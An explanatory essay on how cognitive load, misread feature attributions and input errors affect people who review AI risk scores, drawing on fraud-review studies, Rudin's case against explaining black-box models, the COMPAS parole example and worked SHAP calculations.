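# Human error and cognitive load when people review AI decisions with explanations

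## Reviewers, explanations and mental effort

Many organisations let an AI system score a case and then have a person check the result, for instance before blocking a payment or opening an investigation into a family. The software often adds an explanation, commonly a short chart of the inputs that pushed the score up or down, in the hope that seeing the reasons will help the reviewer catch more of the system's mistakes. Critics think explanations can make reviews worse, because they take effort to read, people often misread them, and they add a step between the data and the decision where something can go wrong. Researchers have tested this concern in laboratories and workplaces, and found that explanations sometimes help and sometimes don't.

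One example is fraud review at a large online retailer, described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). A model gives every purchase a fraud-risk score from 0 to 1000. The retailer's system automatically approves purchases that score under 500 (about 82%) and rejects those that score above 617 (about 3%). Professional fraud analysts review the rest. An analyst sees the score, the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the location of the buyer's internet address and the history of the card or account. In some versions of the screen, a panel also lists the six inputs that most affected the score, with red for those that pushed it toward fraud and green for those that pushed it away. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same setting, reported that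 the model could use 111 inputs. The analyst takes about a minute to review the purchase and approve it, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

The analyst is a *reviewer*, a person who checks an AI system's output before or after it takes effect and can accept, change or reject it. The *decision pathway* is the whole chain from the shipping address the buyer typed in, through the score and the coloured panel, to the analyst's click on "approve". The retailer's model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It is a *black-box model* because nobody can follow so many trees by hand. The term also covers models whose owners keep the workings secret. An *interpretable model* is simple or constrained enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, such as a points system that adds two for a new account and three for a mismatched address.

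The coloured panel is a *post-hoc explanation*, because a separate method produces it after the retailer has built the model. More specifically, it is a *feature attribution*, a list of scores for how much each input contributed to one prediction. One widely used method, SHAP, divides the prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Because the panel is calculated separately, it may not match what the model computed. Researchers call the closeness of this match *faithfulness*. The possible mismatch is central to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument against explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions.

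### Why reviewers get explanations

Explanations are meant to save reviewers time and improve their judgement. Jesus and colleagues expected the panel to speed analysts up by pointing them to the information that most influenced the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues hoped it would also help analysts decide when to confirm the score and when to override it. Other reasons for providing explanations have less to do with the individual case. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, list trust, fairness and accountability, and point out that European data-protection law already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions but does not specify how much detail to give.

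The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 contains its rules on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under paragraph 4, a high-risk system must reach its users in a form that enables the people overseeing it "to correctly interpret" its output, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts the ability to interpret outputs correctly and awareness of automation bias among the article's key requirements.

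The wording mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, so it does not require anyone to attach a feature attribution to each decision. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no test of whether an overseer has interpreted the output correctly. A provider might well cite an explanation panel as evidence of compliance, but if reviewers routinely misread the panel, it would be poor evidence that they can interpret the output.

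The oversight duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These dates come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply (Data Protection Report, 2026).

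### Working memory and cognitive load

People can hold and combine only a little new information at a time. Psychologists call the store they use for this *working memory*, and the demand a task places on it *cognitive load*. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, gave the best-known figure for the limit, a span of about seven digits in immediate memory. But Miller suspected that the number's recurrence across different tasks was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

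Later estimates are lower. The psychologist Nelson Cowan proposed a limit of about four chunks, a chunk being a group of items that a person treats as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks to someone who recognises each group. The limit also depends on the material. The same paper reports experiments in which people remembered around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes the definition and measurement of the limit as still debated, so a designer cannot use either four or seven to decide how many bars to put in a chart.

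How items relate to one another matters at least as much as how many there are. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, compare memorising chemical symbols with solving an equation. A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about Cl standing for chlorine, so although the list is long and difficult to learn, the student never has to hold more than one entry in mind. To solve 3x = 9, a beginner works from 3x = 9 through 3x/3 = 9/3 to x = 3. These steps contain 15 symbols, which the beginner has to process together because none of them makes sense without the others. Chen and colleagues call this interdependence *element interactivity*, and they reserve the word "complex" for tasks that have a lot of it.

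In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) tested how well people interpret graphs of variables whose effects depend on one another. In a fraud review, an interaction of three variables might be that night-time orders are riskier, but mainly on new accounts and mainly when the parcel is going abroad. The participants, 30 academics according to the University of Queensland (2005), had to complete written descriptions to match sets of bar graphs. Their accuracy and speed both dropped when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and at five they did no better than chance.

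A reviewer can read six coloured bars one at a time with very little effort. It takes more effort to weigh them together, for example to decide whether a long green bar for a familiar address outweighs two shorter red ones, and whether any of this fits the order history further down the screen.

Cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed from the 1980s onward to improve teaching, sorts these demands by their source. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) sets out its current form. *Intrinsic load* comes from the number of interacting elements in the material, given what the person already knows. The limits of working memory effectively disappear for information that a person has already organised in long-term memory. Lalor and Guo, who apply the theory to algorithms, give the example of the dot product, which multiplies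 pairs of numbers and adds up the results. Someone who knows it handles it as one unit, while someone who doesn't has to track every multiplication and addition. For professional judgement, *Evidence-based teaching* gives medical diagnosis as a case of high intrinsic load, which falls for people with extensive prior knowledge.

*Extraneous load* comes from the way material is presented. Two effects that Sweller and colleagues describe apply to explanation panels. In the split-attention effect, learners struggle when a geometry diagram is separated from its solution steps, because they must mentally combine the two before either makes sense. In the redundancy effect, people who saw only a diagram of blood flow through the heart and lungs did better than people who also saw a text with the same content, because the second group spent effort discovering that the two matched. An attribution panel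 can cause the first problem by sitting far from the record it refers to, and the second by repeating what an experienced analyst has already noticed. The fraud analysts whom Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed suggested changing the interface itself to draw attention to the relevant parts of the transaction, so that they didn't have to scan all of it. This is close to the standard remedy for split attention.

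*Germane load* is the working memory that a person devotes to learning the material itself. In 1998 Sweller and colleagues treated it as a third kind of load that replaced extraneous load when extraneous load fell. Better presentation should then have left the total load unchanged, but numerous studies measured a drop. Sweller and colleagues now hold that germane load adds nothing to the total and only describes a shift of effort from the presentation to the content. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* quotes Slava Kalyuga, who has argued that the traditional concept may be redundant. For a reviewer, germane load would come from learning how the model behaves, which might help over hundreds of cases even if it slows down the first few.

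The theory allows for explanations that make work easier. Chen and colleagues note that writing down some of the interacting elements reduces the number a person must hold in mind, and an on-screen panel could do the same for a reviewer. Beginners also learn more from a worked solution than from solving the problem unaided, but that advantage can vanish or reverse for people with more expertise. A panel that helps a trainee might therefore hinder an experienced reviewer.

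The theory may not fully apply to reviewers, because it concerns students who are learning and a reviewer's main job is to decide. Sweller and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the early experiments never compared load directly. The experimenters changed the teaching materials, saw better results and took those results as support for the theory. Finding out whether an explanation burdens a reviewer therefore requires measuring the load directly.

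### Effort, misreading and wrong decisions

How hard reviewers work, whether they misread the explanation, and whether their decisions are wrong can vary independently, though arguments about explanations often conflate them. In the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts took an average of 51 seconds per decision when they had the transaction data and the score, and 67 seconds when they also had a SHAP panel. Mistakes cost the retailer 8.9% of possible revenue without the panel and 9.7% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

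A reviewer can make a mistake without mental strain and without misreading the explanation. For example, an analyst might glance at a row of green bars, correctly understand that these inputs lowered the score, and approve a fraudulent purchase in ten seconds. Researchers call this *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Another analyst might misread a red bar as proof that the buyer did something suspicious and still reach the right answer from the order history.

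Response time is the simplest measure of effort, but it is crude. Jesus and colleagues warn that it was their most volatile measure, because a bad connection or a distraction also lengthens it. The averages of 51 and 67 seconds include a ten-minute penalty for each purchase that an analyst escalated, so part of the gap reflects escalations rather than reading. A quick response may mean either that the panel was clear or that the reviewer skipped it.

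Researchers therefore also ask people how hard the work felt. The standard questionnaire is the NASA-TLX, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, averaged all the ratings except physical demand. *ContextBuddy* (2025), in which people classified security alerts with the help of AI explanations, used seven-point ratings of statements such as "This task was very complex." An overall score of this kind doesn't show whether the work felt hard because the case was difficult or because a chart was badly drawn. Psychologists have built questionnaires that try to distinguish such causes, including those in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, which score intrinsic, extraneous and germane load separately.

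Researchers can test whether people misread an explanation by asking them what it means, or by using *forward simulation*, in which a person sees a case and its explanation and predicts the model's output. Some studies in Lalor and Guo's survey of the field score the speed of these predictions, and others score their accuracy. Forward simulation tests understanding of the model, which is only part of a reviewer's job. A person who predicts every output correctly may still accept all of the model's errors. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at forward simulation did not predict how well explanations helped people with a real task.

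Decision accuracy, the share of cases that the reviewer gets right, is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases and how serious each kind of mistake is. About 15% of the purchases in the 2022 fraud study were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time. When the analysts first received the model's score, their accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%, but the revenue lost to mistakes barely changed. Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer honest customers, and rejecting one costs this retailer less than approving a fraudulent purchase.

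Effort can still lead to wrong decisions indirectly, because people avoid it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) draws on earlier research in which mental effort strongly influenced whether people tried to understand an explanation, and whether they checked and overrode an AI system's mistakes. Few studies trace every step from mental effort to a wrong decision. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found only one paper that explored how cognitive load affects the perceived usefulness of explanations.

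## The argument that more steps bring more mistakes, and the COMPAS case

Rudin (2018) gives the best-known statement of this concern in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that people who make high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, should use interpretable models, partly because a black box with an explanation can lead to "an overly complicated decision pathway that is ripe for human error". Her grounds are that staff make mistakes when they enter the data a complicated model needs, and that an explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Elsewhere, she says that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

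### Typing errors and the number of inputs

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts, jails and parole boards use to estimate risks, such as the chance that a person will be arrested again. A staff member fills in a questionnaire, partly from the person's own answers, and the software turns it into scores from 1 to 10. The questionnaire has 137 items, requires an interview and takes an hour to complete, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's fact sheet *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*.

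Rudin puts the number of inputs at more than 130 and supposes that staff get 1% of them wrong. The chance of entering all 130 correctly is then 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. Rudin says only that more than half would.

For comparison she offers a model with only three inputs: age, sex and the number of prior offences. The CORELS algorithm produced the model, a list of three rules, from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list that minimises the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to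 be included.

On the Broward County data, the three rules had rates of false alarms and missed arrests similar to those of COMPAS. At the same 1% error rate, about 3% of forms would contain a mistake (1 − 0.99³). Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, later wrote that they don't recommend using this rule list, but they value it because anyone can see what it computes and criticise it.

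The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, so that an error in one answer doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Real mistakes probably cluster, because a tired clerk can make several on one form or copy a whole page from the wrong person's file. In the extreme case, where every form is either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 1% of forms would contain an error, whether they had three inputs or 130. The 1% rate is also an assumption. Many errors would be harmless, since a mistake matters only if it moves the score enough to change a decision.

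The company that sells COMPAS, equivant (formerly Northpointe), disputes the figure of 137 inputs used in a January 2018 article in the journal *Science Advances*. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those items measure a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk, and the risk assessment "has six inputs only". With six inputs, the share of forms with an error falls to about 6%.

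However, some of the company's inputs are built from many answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used the COMPAS documentation to count the questionnaire items behind each score. The score for violent reoffending combines two age variables with three subscales. The subscales use 26 items in total, with 9 about past violence, 5 about failures to comply with court or probation conditions, and 12 about work and education. The score for general reoffending also uses 26 items, from a different mix of subscales. A mistake in any item can affect the final score, so 26 is a better number to use here than six. With 26 items, about 23% of forms would contain an error, or 25% if the two ages are included.

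| What the count includes | Inputs | Forms with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule list | 3 | 3% |
| COMPAS risk assessment, as counted by equivant | 6 | 6% |
| Questionnaire items behind one COMPAS reoffending score | 26 | 23% |
| COMPAS, as counted by Rudin | 130 | 73% |

Rudin and colleagues accepted in 2020 that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. The 73% figure is therefore far too high for an error that could affect a reoffending score, though 23% is still nearly eight times the figure for the rule list. Staff still have to collect the other items. COMPAS remains in use. In *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a New Mexico jail, Severson (2026) describes the same 137 questions and notes that the weights are still secret.

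These percentages don't depend on whether the model is a black box or whether anyone explains it. A simple points system with 130 inputs would have an error on 73% of its forms, and a neural network with three inputs would have one on 3%. Interpretable models often use fewer inputs, so the calculation has some practical relevance, but it is an argument for short forms. COMPAS is also an awkward example of a complicated model. Rudin acknowledges that it is a black box only because the company keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests a person could otherwise follow the model. Although the passage is about explanations causing human error, she cites no experiment in which people misread an explanation.

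A transparent model can also receive bad data. Rudin and colleagues describe how an error in a transparent scoring system led to the release of a dangerous person, who committed a murder while on bail. They claim that errors in a complicated or secret model are harder to find. When they examined the Broward County records, they found people with long criminal histories and surprisingly low COMPAS scores. They couldn't tell whether these were mistakes, because they had neither the formula nor all of the answers.

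### The Glenn Rodríguez case

Rudin's main evidence that input errors affect real decisions is the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler reported it in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) and in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), the article Rudin cites.

At 16, Rodríguez took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died, and he went to prison for it. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, had spent years training service dogs for wounded veterans, and had a job waiting for him. In July 2016 the parole board refused to release him, citing, among other reasons, his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

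New York's version of COMPAS accounts for misconduct using both the prisoner's formal record of infractions and the evaluator's opinion, given in answer to question 19, on whether the prisoner seems to have "notable disciplinary issues". The staff member who completed Rodríguez's assessment ticked "yes".

Rodríguez worked out how much that answer mattered by comparing his results with those of other prisoners. One man had the same answers except on question 19. Another had also received a "yes", but his score fell from 8 to 1 when staff reassessed him and changed only that answer to "no". Rodríguez complained in writing. In September 2016 the prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed, also in writing, that the answer should change and that the original assessment shouldn't go to his next hearing. Nobody produced a new assessment, even after he filed a formal grievance. In January 2017 he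 went back to the board with the same score, argued that it didn't represent him, and won parole. He left prison in mid-May.

Wexler's two articles differ on what the prisoner's complaint achieved. According to Washington Monthly, he showed that the error mattered and convinced the coordinator. According to The New York Times, he couldn't explain the error's effect without knowing the weights, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct the error. In both accounts, the faulty score stayed in place.

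The case shows that one wrong answer can count against a person at a parole hearing, but it fits Rudin's argument poorly. The mistake was a bad judgement rather than a typing slip, and a much shorter form could have included the same question. The mistake also affected the misconduct score, which is separate from the reoffending scores, so the counts of six and 26 inputs don't apply to it. Most importantly, there was no explanation to misread. Washington Monthly reported that neither Rodríguez nor the board knew how the software had calculated the score. The company's researchers have since written that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues reply that the person being scored doesn't have this access.

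An explanation might have helped here. If the board had seen a chart with question 19 at the top, a member could have compared that answer with the clean disciplinary record and asked why they didn't match. The chart wouldn't have guaranteed a correction, because staff had already admitted the mistake without fixing it.

### Two models to check

Rudin's second ground relates more closely to the concern about explanations. Suppose a fraud analyst sees a panel that shows a mismatched shipping address in green, as a reason to trust the purchase. The buyer may have mistyped the address, the model may have learned a strange pattern, or the explanation method may have misreported what the model did. An interpretable model rules out the last possibility because the screen shows the calculation that produced the score. *Data over dialogue* (2025) makes a similar point about medicine. It calls a post-hoc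 explanation "another layer of uncertainty", since it may be unclear how the explanation method works and how faithful it is.

But a second model can also make faults in the first easier to find. Rudin herself gives the example of a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. The benefit in that example goes to developers, who can spend days investigating a model. A fraud analyst with a minute per purchase has little time to troubleshoot either model.

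Rudin also points out that a judge often knows things the model doesn't and has to combine them with the score. COMPAS, for example, doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. The judge is supposed to add that separately, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already covers it will leave it out of the decision. A plain list of the inputs would prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't tell the judge how much to adjust. Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge who can't see how many points the defendant received for age or criminal history has no scale for weighing a new fact, such as the defendant joining a drug treatment programme. A points system provides that scale, and a faithful feature attribution could provide a rough one.

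### Explanations that are right 90% of the time

Rudin argues that if a tenth of explanations are wrong and nobody knows which ones, people can't trust any of them. At that error rate, a fraud analyst reviewing one purchase a minute would see about six wrong explanations an hour.

The 90% in this argument is how often the explanation, a small predictive model built to copy the black box, matches the black box's output. An organisation that has both models can run them on every case and flag the 10% where their outputs differ, so those cases needn't mislead a reviewer. The other 90% are harder, because the two models may reach the same output for different reasons.

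Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions using race instead. The explanation given to a judge would then be that the original model rated a defendant as high-risk because he is Black, although it never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. High agreement between the two models can't rule out this kind of error. SHAP divides up a prediction instead of making a second one, so the 90% figure doesn't apply directly to SHAP.

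Rudin goes further and says explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, she reasons, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the black box. She suggests calling these explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by the philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), accepts that these explanations are approximations but denies that this makes them useless. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients rely on explanations from doctors that often don't match how the doctor reached the judgement. The paper also cites experiments in which explanations helped people, including one where radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model.

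The comparison with science has a weakness, because a physicist who ignores friction knows what the calculation leaves out and roughly when that will matter, while a reviewer looking at a coloured panel usually doesn't know where it departs from the model. The experiments support the defence better. They test whether people decide better with the approximation than without it, and an imperfect explanation could still improve their decisions.

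A more recent criticism is that explanations are inconsistent. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), two almost identical cases can receive the same prediction and very different explanations. The paper argues that such an explanation is worse than none where the law requires consistent reasons, because it gives a false impression of transparency. This is a serious problem for someone in Rodríguez's position, who needs to know which answer to challenge. The harm is less certain for a reviewer, since it depends on how much the explanation influences the decision.

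### When no simple model does as well

The main argument for explaining black boxes is that they may be more accurate than models simple enough to understand directly. If a hospital replaced its best model with a simpler one that missed more tumours, patients would be harmed. An explanation lets the hospital keep the better model while giving doctors some idea of how it reached its result.

Rudin responds that people give up on simple models too early. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age, income or number of previous arrests, she finds that simple and complicated models usually perform about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Her team found faults in the data because they could interpret the results, and correcting those faults improved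 accuracy much more. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on chance, so no model can predict it very accurately. Many different models then reach nearly the same accuracy, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*, and a large enough group of them is likely to include a simple one. The argument is weaker where the input determines the right answer. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so making a model more complicated can keep improving its accuracy. Rudin acknowledges that very complex neural networks now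 dominate image and language tasks. In the 2018 paper she described an image classifier that compares parts of a bird photograph with stored examples. It is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it came from, but much more complex than a three-rule list.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the accuracy gap between black boxes and a *generalized additive model* (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up one separate curve for each input. They used 13 real datasets of tabular data, the kind of problem where Rudin's claim should be strongest. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing scores 0.5. The black boxes averaged 0.917 and the GAM 0.900, which means the black boxes would put about 17 more pairs in every thousand in the right order.

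Selbæk and Hammer also tested how much of a black box's predictive ability its explanations convey. For each input, they averaged the SHAP scores into a curve, then added the curves together and used the total to make predictions. These predictions scored 0.895, almost as high as the GAM's. They conclude that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, and that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's position but don't settle the debate.

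The result is less favourable to explanations than it first appears. Software rebuilt the predictions from the curves, so no person had to read them. Selbæk and Hammer point out that an explanation spread over forty inputs could do well on their test and still be useless in practice. They also attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to interactions between inputs, which no set of separate curves can show. A reviewer would learn about as much from those curves as from the GAM, and the extra accuracy would come from the part of the model that the curves leave out. Rudin could also object that a single ready-made GAM is a weak test of her claim, since she expects the best interpretable models to come from repeatedly examining the results and improving the data.

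The two sides are closer on policy than they appear in this dispute. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. That would still allow a black box clearly more accurate than every interpretable alternative. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that a hospital or court could see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

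## What a feature-attribution score says and does not say

A correctly calculated feature attribution can still mislead a reviewer. The scores divide a prediction among the inputs according to a fixed rule, but people tend to read them as answers to other questions, such as what would happen if an input were different. Those readings fail because of how the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate the scores.

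### How LIME and SHAP calculate scores

LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour on similar cases. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method and tried it on a classifier that sorted online messages into Christianity and atheism. For each message, LIME made copies with random words deleted and ran them through the classifier. It then fitted a weighted sum of a few words to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The classifier was 94% accurate on messages it hadn't seen, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. Of the training messages containing "Posting", 99% were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model's behaviour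 is highly irregular even among very similar cases, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully.

SHAP takes its rule from Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction. The calculation starts from a baseline, which is the model's average output over some reference data, such as last year's purchases. It then reveals the inputs of the current case one at a time and records how far the average output moves at each step. The inputs it hasn't yet revealed go on varying as they do in the reference data. Because the size of a step can depend on what came before it, SHAP averages each input's step over every possible order. The score φᵢ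 for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that excludes i, s is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum covers every such set. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random ordering of all the inputs.

The steps lead from the baseline to the prediction whatever their order, so the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property and two others. The other two are that a missing input scores zero, and that an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

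Calculating the scores exactly takes a lot of computation. The retailer's fraud model could use 111 inputs, which form 2¹¹¹ different sets, so software often estimates the scores from a sample of sets. Models built from decision trees, including the retailer's random forest, are an exception. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that an algorithm called TreeSHAP can calculate exact scores for these models in a reasonable time.

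### Two models with the same chart

Suppose a fraud model uses two warning signs, a new account (A) and a delivery address that doesn't match the billing address (B). For simplicity, the baseline is 0.20, the score of one ordinary purchase with neither sign. The purchase under review has both signs and scores 0.80.

In model 1, the score stays at 0.20 with either sign alone and rises to 0.80 only with both. If SHAP adds A first, A contributes nothing and B then contributes 0.60. If it adds B first, the contributions are reversed, so each sign averages 0.30 over the two orders. In model 2, either sign alone raises the score to 0.80, and adding the other doesn't change it. Whichever sign comes first contributes 0.60 and the other contributes nothing, so each again averages 0.30.

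| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | SHAP score for A | SHAP score for B | Effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (needs both) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Model 2 (needs either) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model 3 (adds them up) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

An analyst would see the same two red bars in every row. Suppose she then finds that the buyer has been a customer for years under another email address, so the account isn't new. Correcting that input would return the score to that of an ordinary purchase under model 1 but wouldn't change it under model 2. From the chart, she would naturally expect a drop of 0.30, which is right only for model 3, where each sign adds a fixed amount regardless of the other.

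The calculation is correct. The scores add up to 0.60, the gap between the prediction and the baseline, and that gap should be split equally between the two inputs. The chart doesn't show how the three models differ because it reduces each model's four outputs to a baseline and two scores.

### What people read into the scores

A reader who takes a feature's score as the effect of changing that feature can get the direction wrong as well as the size. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers a model that computes x₁ − x₂² and a person whose x₂ is 4. It calculates that if x₂ ranges evenly from 2 to 8 in the reference data, the Shapley value of x₂ is +12, even though increasing x₂ lowers the output. The score is positive because the squared term subtracts 16 from this person's output and an average of 28 across the reference data. If the reference data range only from 2 to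 5, that average is 13 and the same person's score becomes −3. A positive score therefore means that the current value compares well with the reference data, but it doesn't show whether increasing the value would raise the output.

Plotting many patients' scores together doesn't necessarily show how a prediction would change if one input changed. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a doctor using a model that predicts chronic heart disease. A patient aged 43 has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age, and a plot of other patients' scores shows a value of about zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. But in one of their examples, the age scores of similar patients rise with age, while the prediction for the patient in question falls when only age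 is increased. Changing the age also changes the scores of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and the age plot doesn't show those changes. In another example, even patients of nearly the same age had age scores with opposite signs.

A high score describes the model and isn't evidence of a cause in the world, though some readers take it as such. If a fraud model gives free email addresses a large positive score, the retailer has learned something about the model, not that free email addresses lead people to commit fraud. Making every customer use a paid address wouldn't reduce fraud. Sarpong and Commey report that published research using these methods has made causal claims of this kind, and they argue that a causal reading needs a separate causal model.

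Another mistake is to confuse the units of a score. Software can explain a classifier's output either as a probability or in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. A score of 0.30 in probability means 30 percentage points. In log-odds, adding 0.30 raises a probability of 20% to about 25%, 50% to 57%, and 95% to only 96%. A reader also has to remember the baseline. Data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) described SHAP values as summing to the probability of the predicted class. In the example above, they sum to 0.60, and adding the baseline of 0.20 gives the prediction of 0.80.

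Finally, an input with a score near zero can still affect the prediction, although people take such a score as proof that the input is irrelevant. Suppose a fraud model outputs 0.50 when only one of the card and the delivery address is foreign, and 0.20 when both are foreign or both are domestic. For a purchase where both are foreign, each input raises the prediction by 0.30 if SHAP reveals it first and lowers it by 0.30 if SHAP reveals it second, so each gets a score of exactly zero. Changing either input alone would raise the prediction from 0.20 to 0.50.

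*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and proves that a relevant input can score zero in the same case where an irrelevant one doesn't. It counts an input as relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends such examples to models that predict numbers, and observes that SHAP has kept growing in popularity regardless.

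### Inputs that carry the same information

Real data often contain near-copies of the same fact. Suppose the age of an account raises a fraud score by 0.60, and the retailer's data record that age in both days and months. If the model relies on the two columns equally, SHAP gives each 0.30, because interchangeable inputs must receive equal scores. An address mismatch that adds 0.40 would then top the panel, although account age matters more. With enough near-copies, account age could drop off a list of the top six inputs.

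If the model uses only the days column, the scores depend on how SHAP fills in the inputs it treats as unknown. One version draws them from the reference data without regard to the known inputs. It gives the days column 0.60 and the unused months column zero. It also runs the model on impossible cases, such as an account that is 3,000 days and two months old, for which the output may be meaningless. Another version draws only values that fit the known inputs. Because the number of months nearly determines the number of days, this version gives each column 0.30, even though the model doesn't use months. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the second way and then offered the first as a shortcut that assumes the inputs are independent. Sarpong and Commey point out that the versions differ when inputs are not independent, so a report of "the Shapley value" is incomplete unless it names the version.

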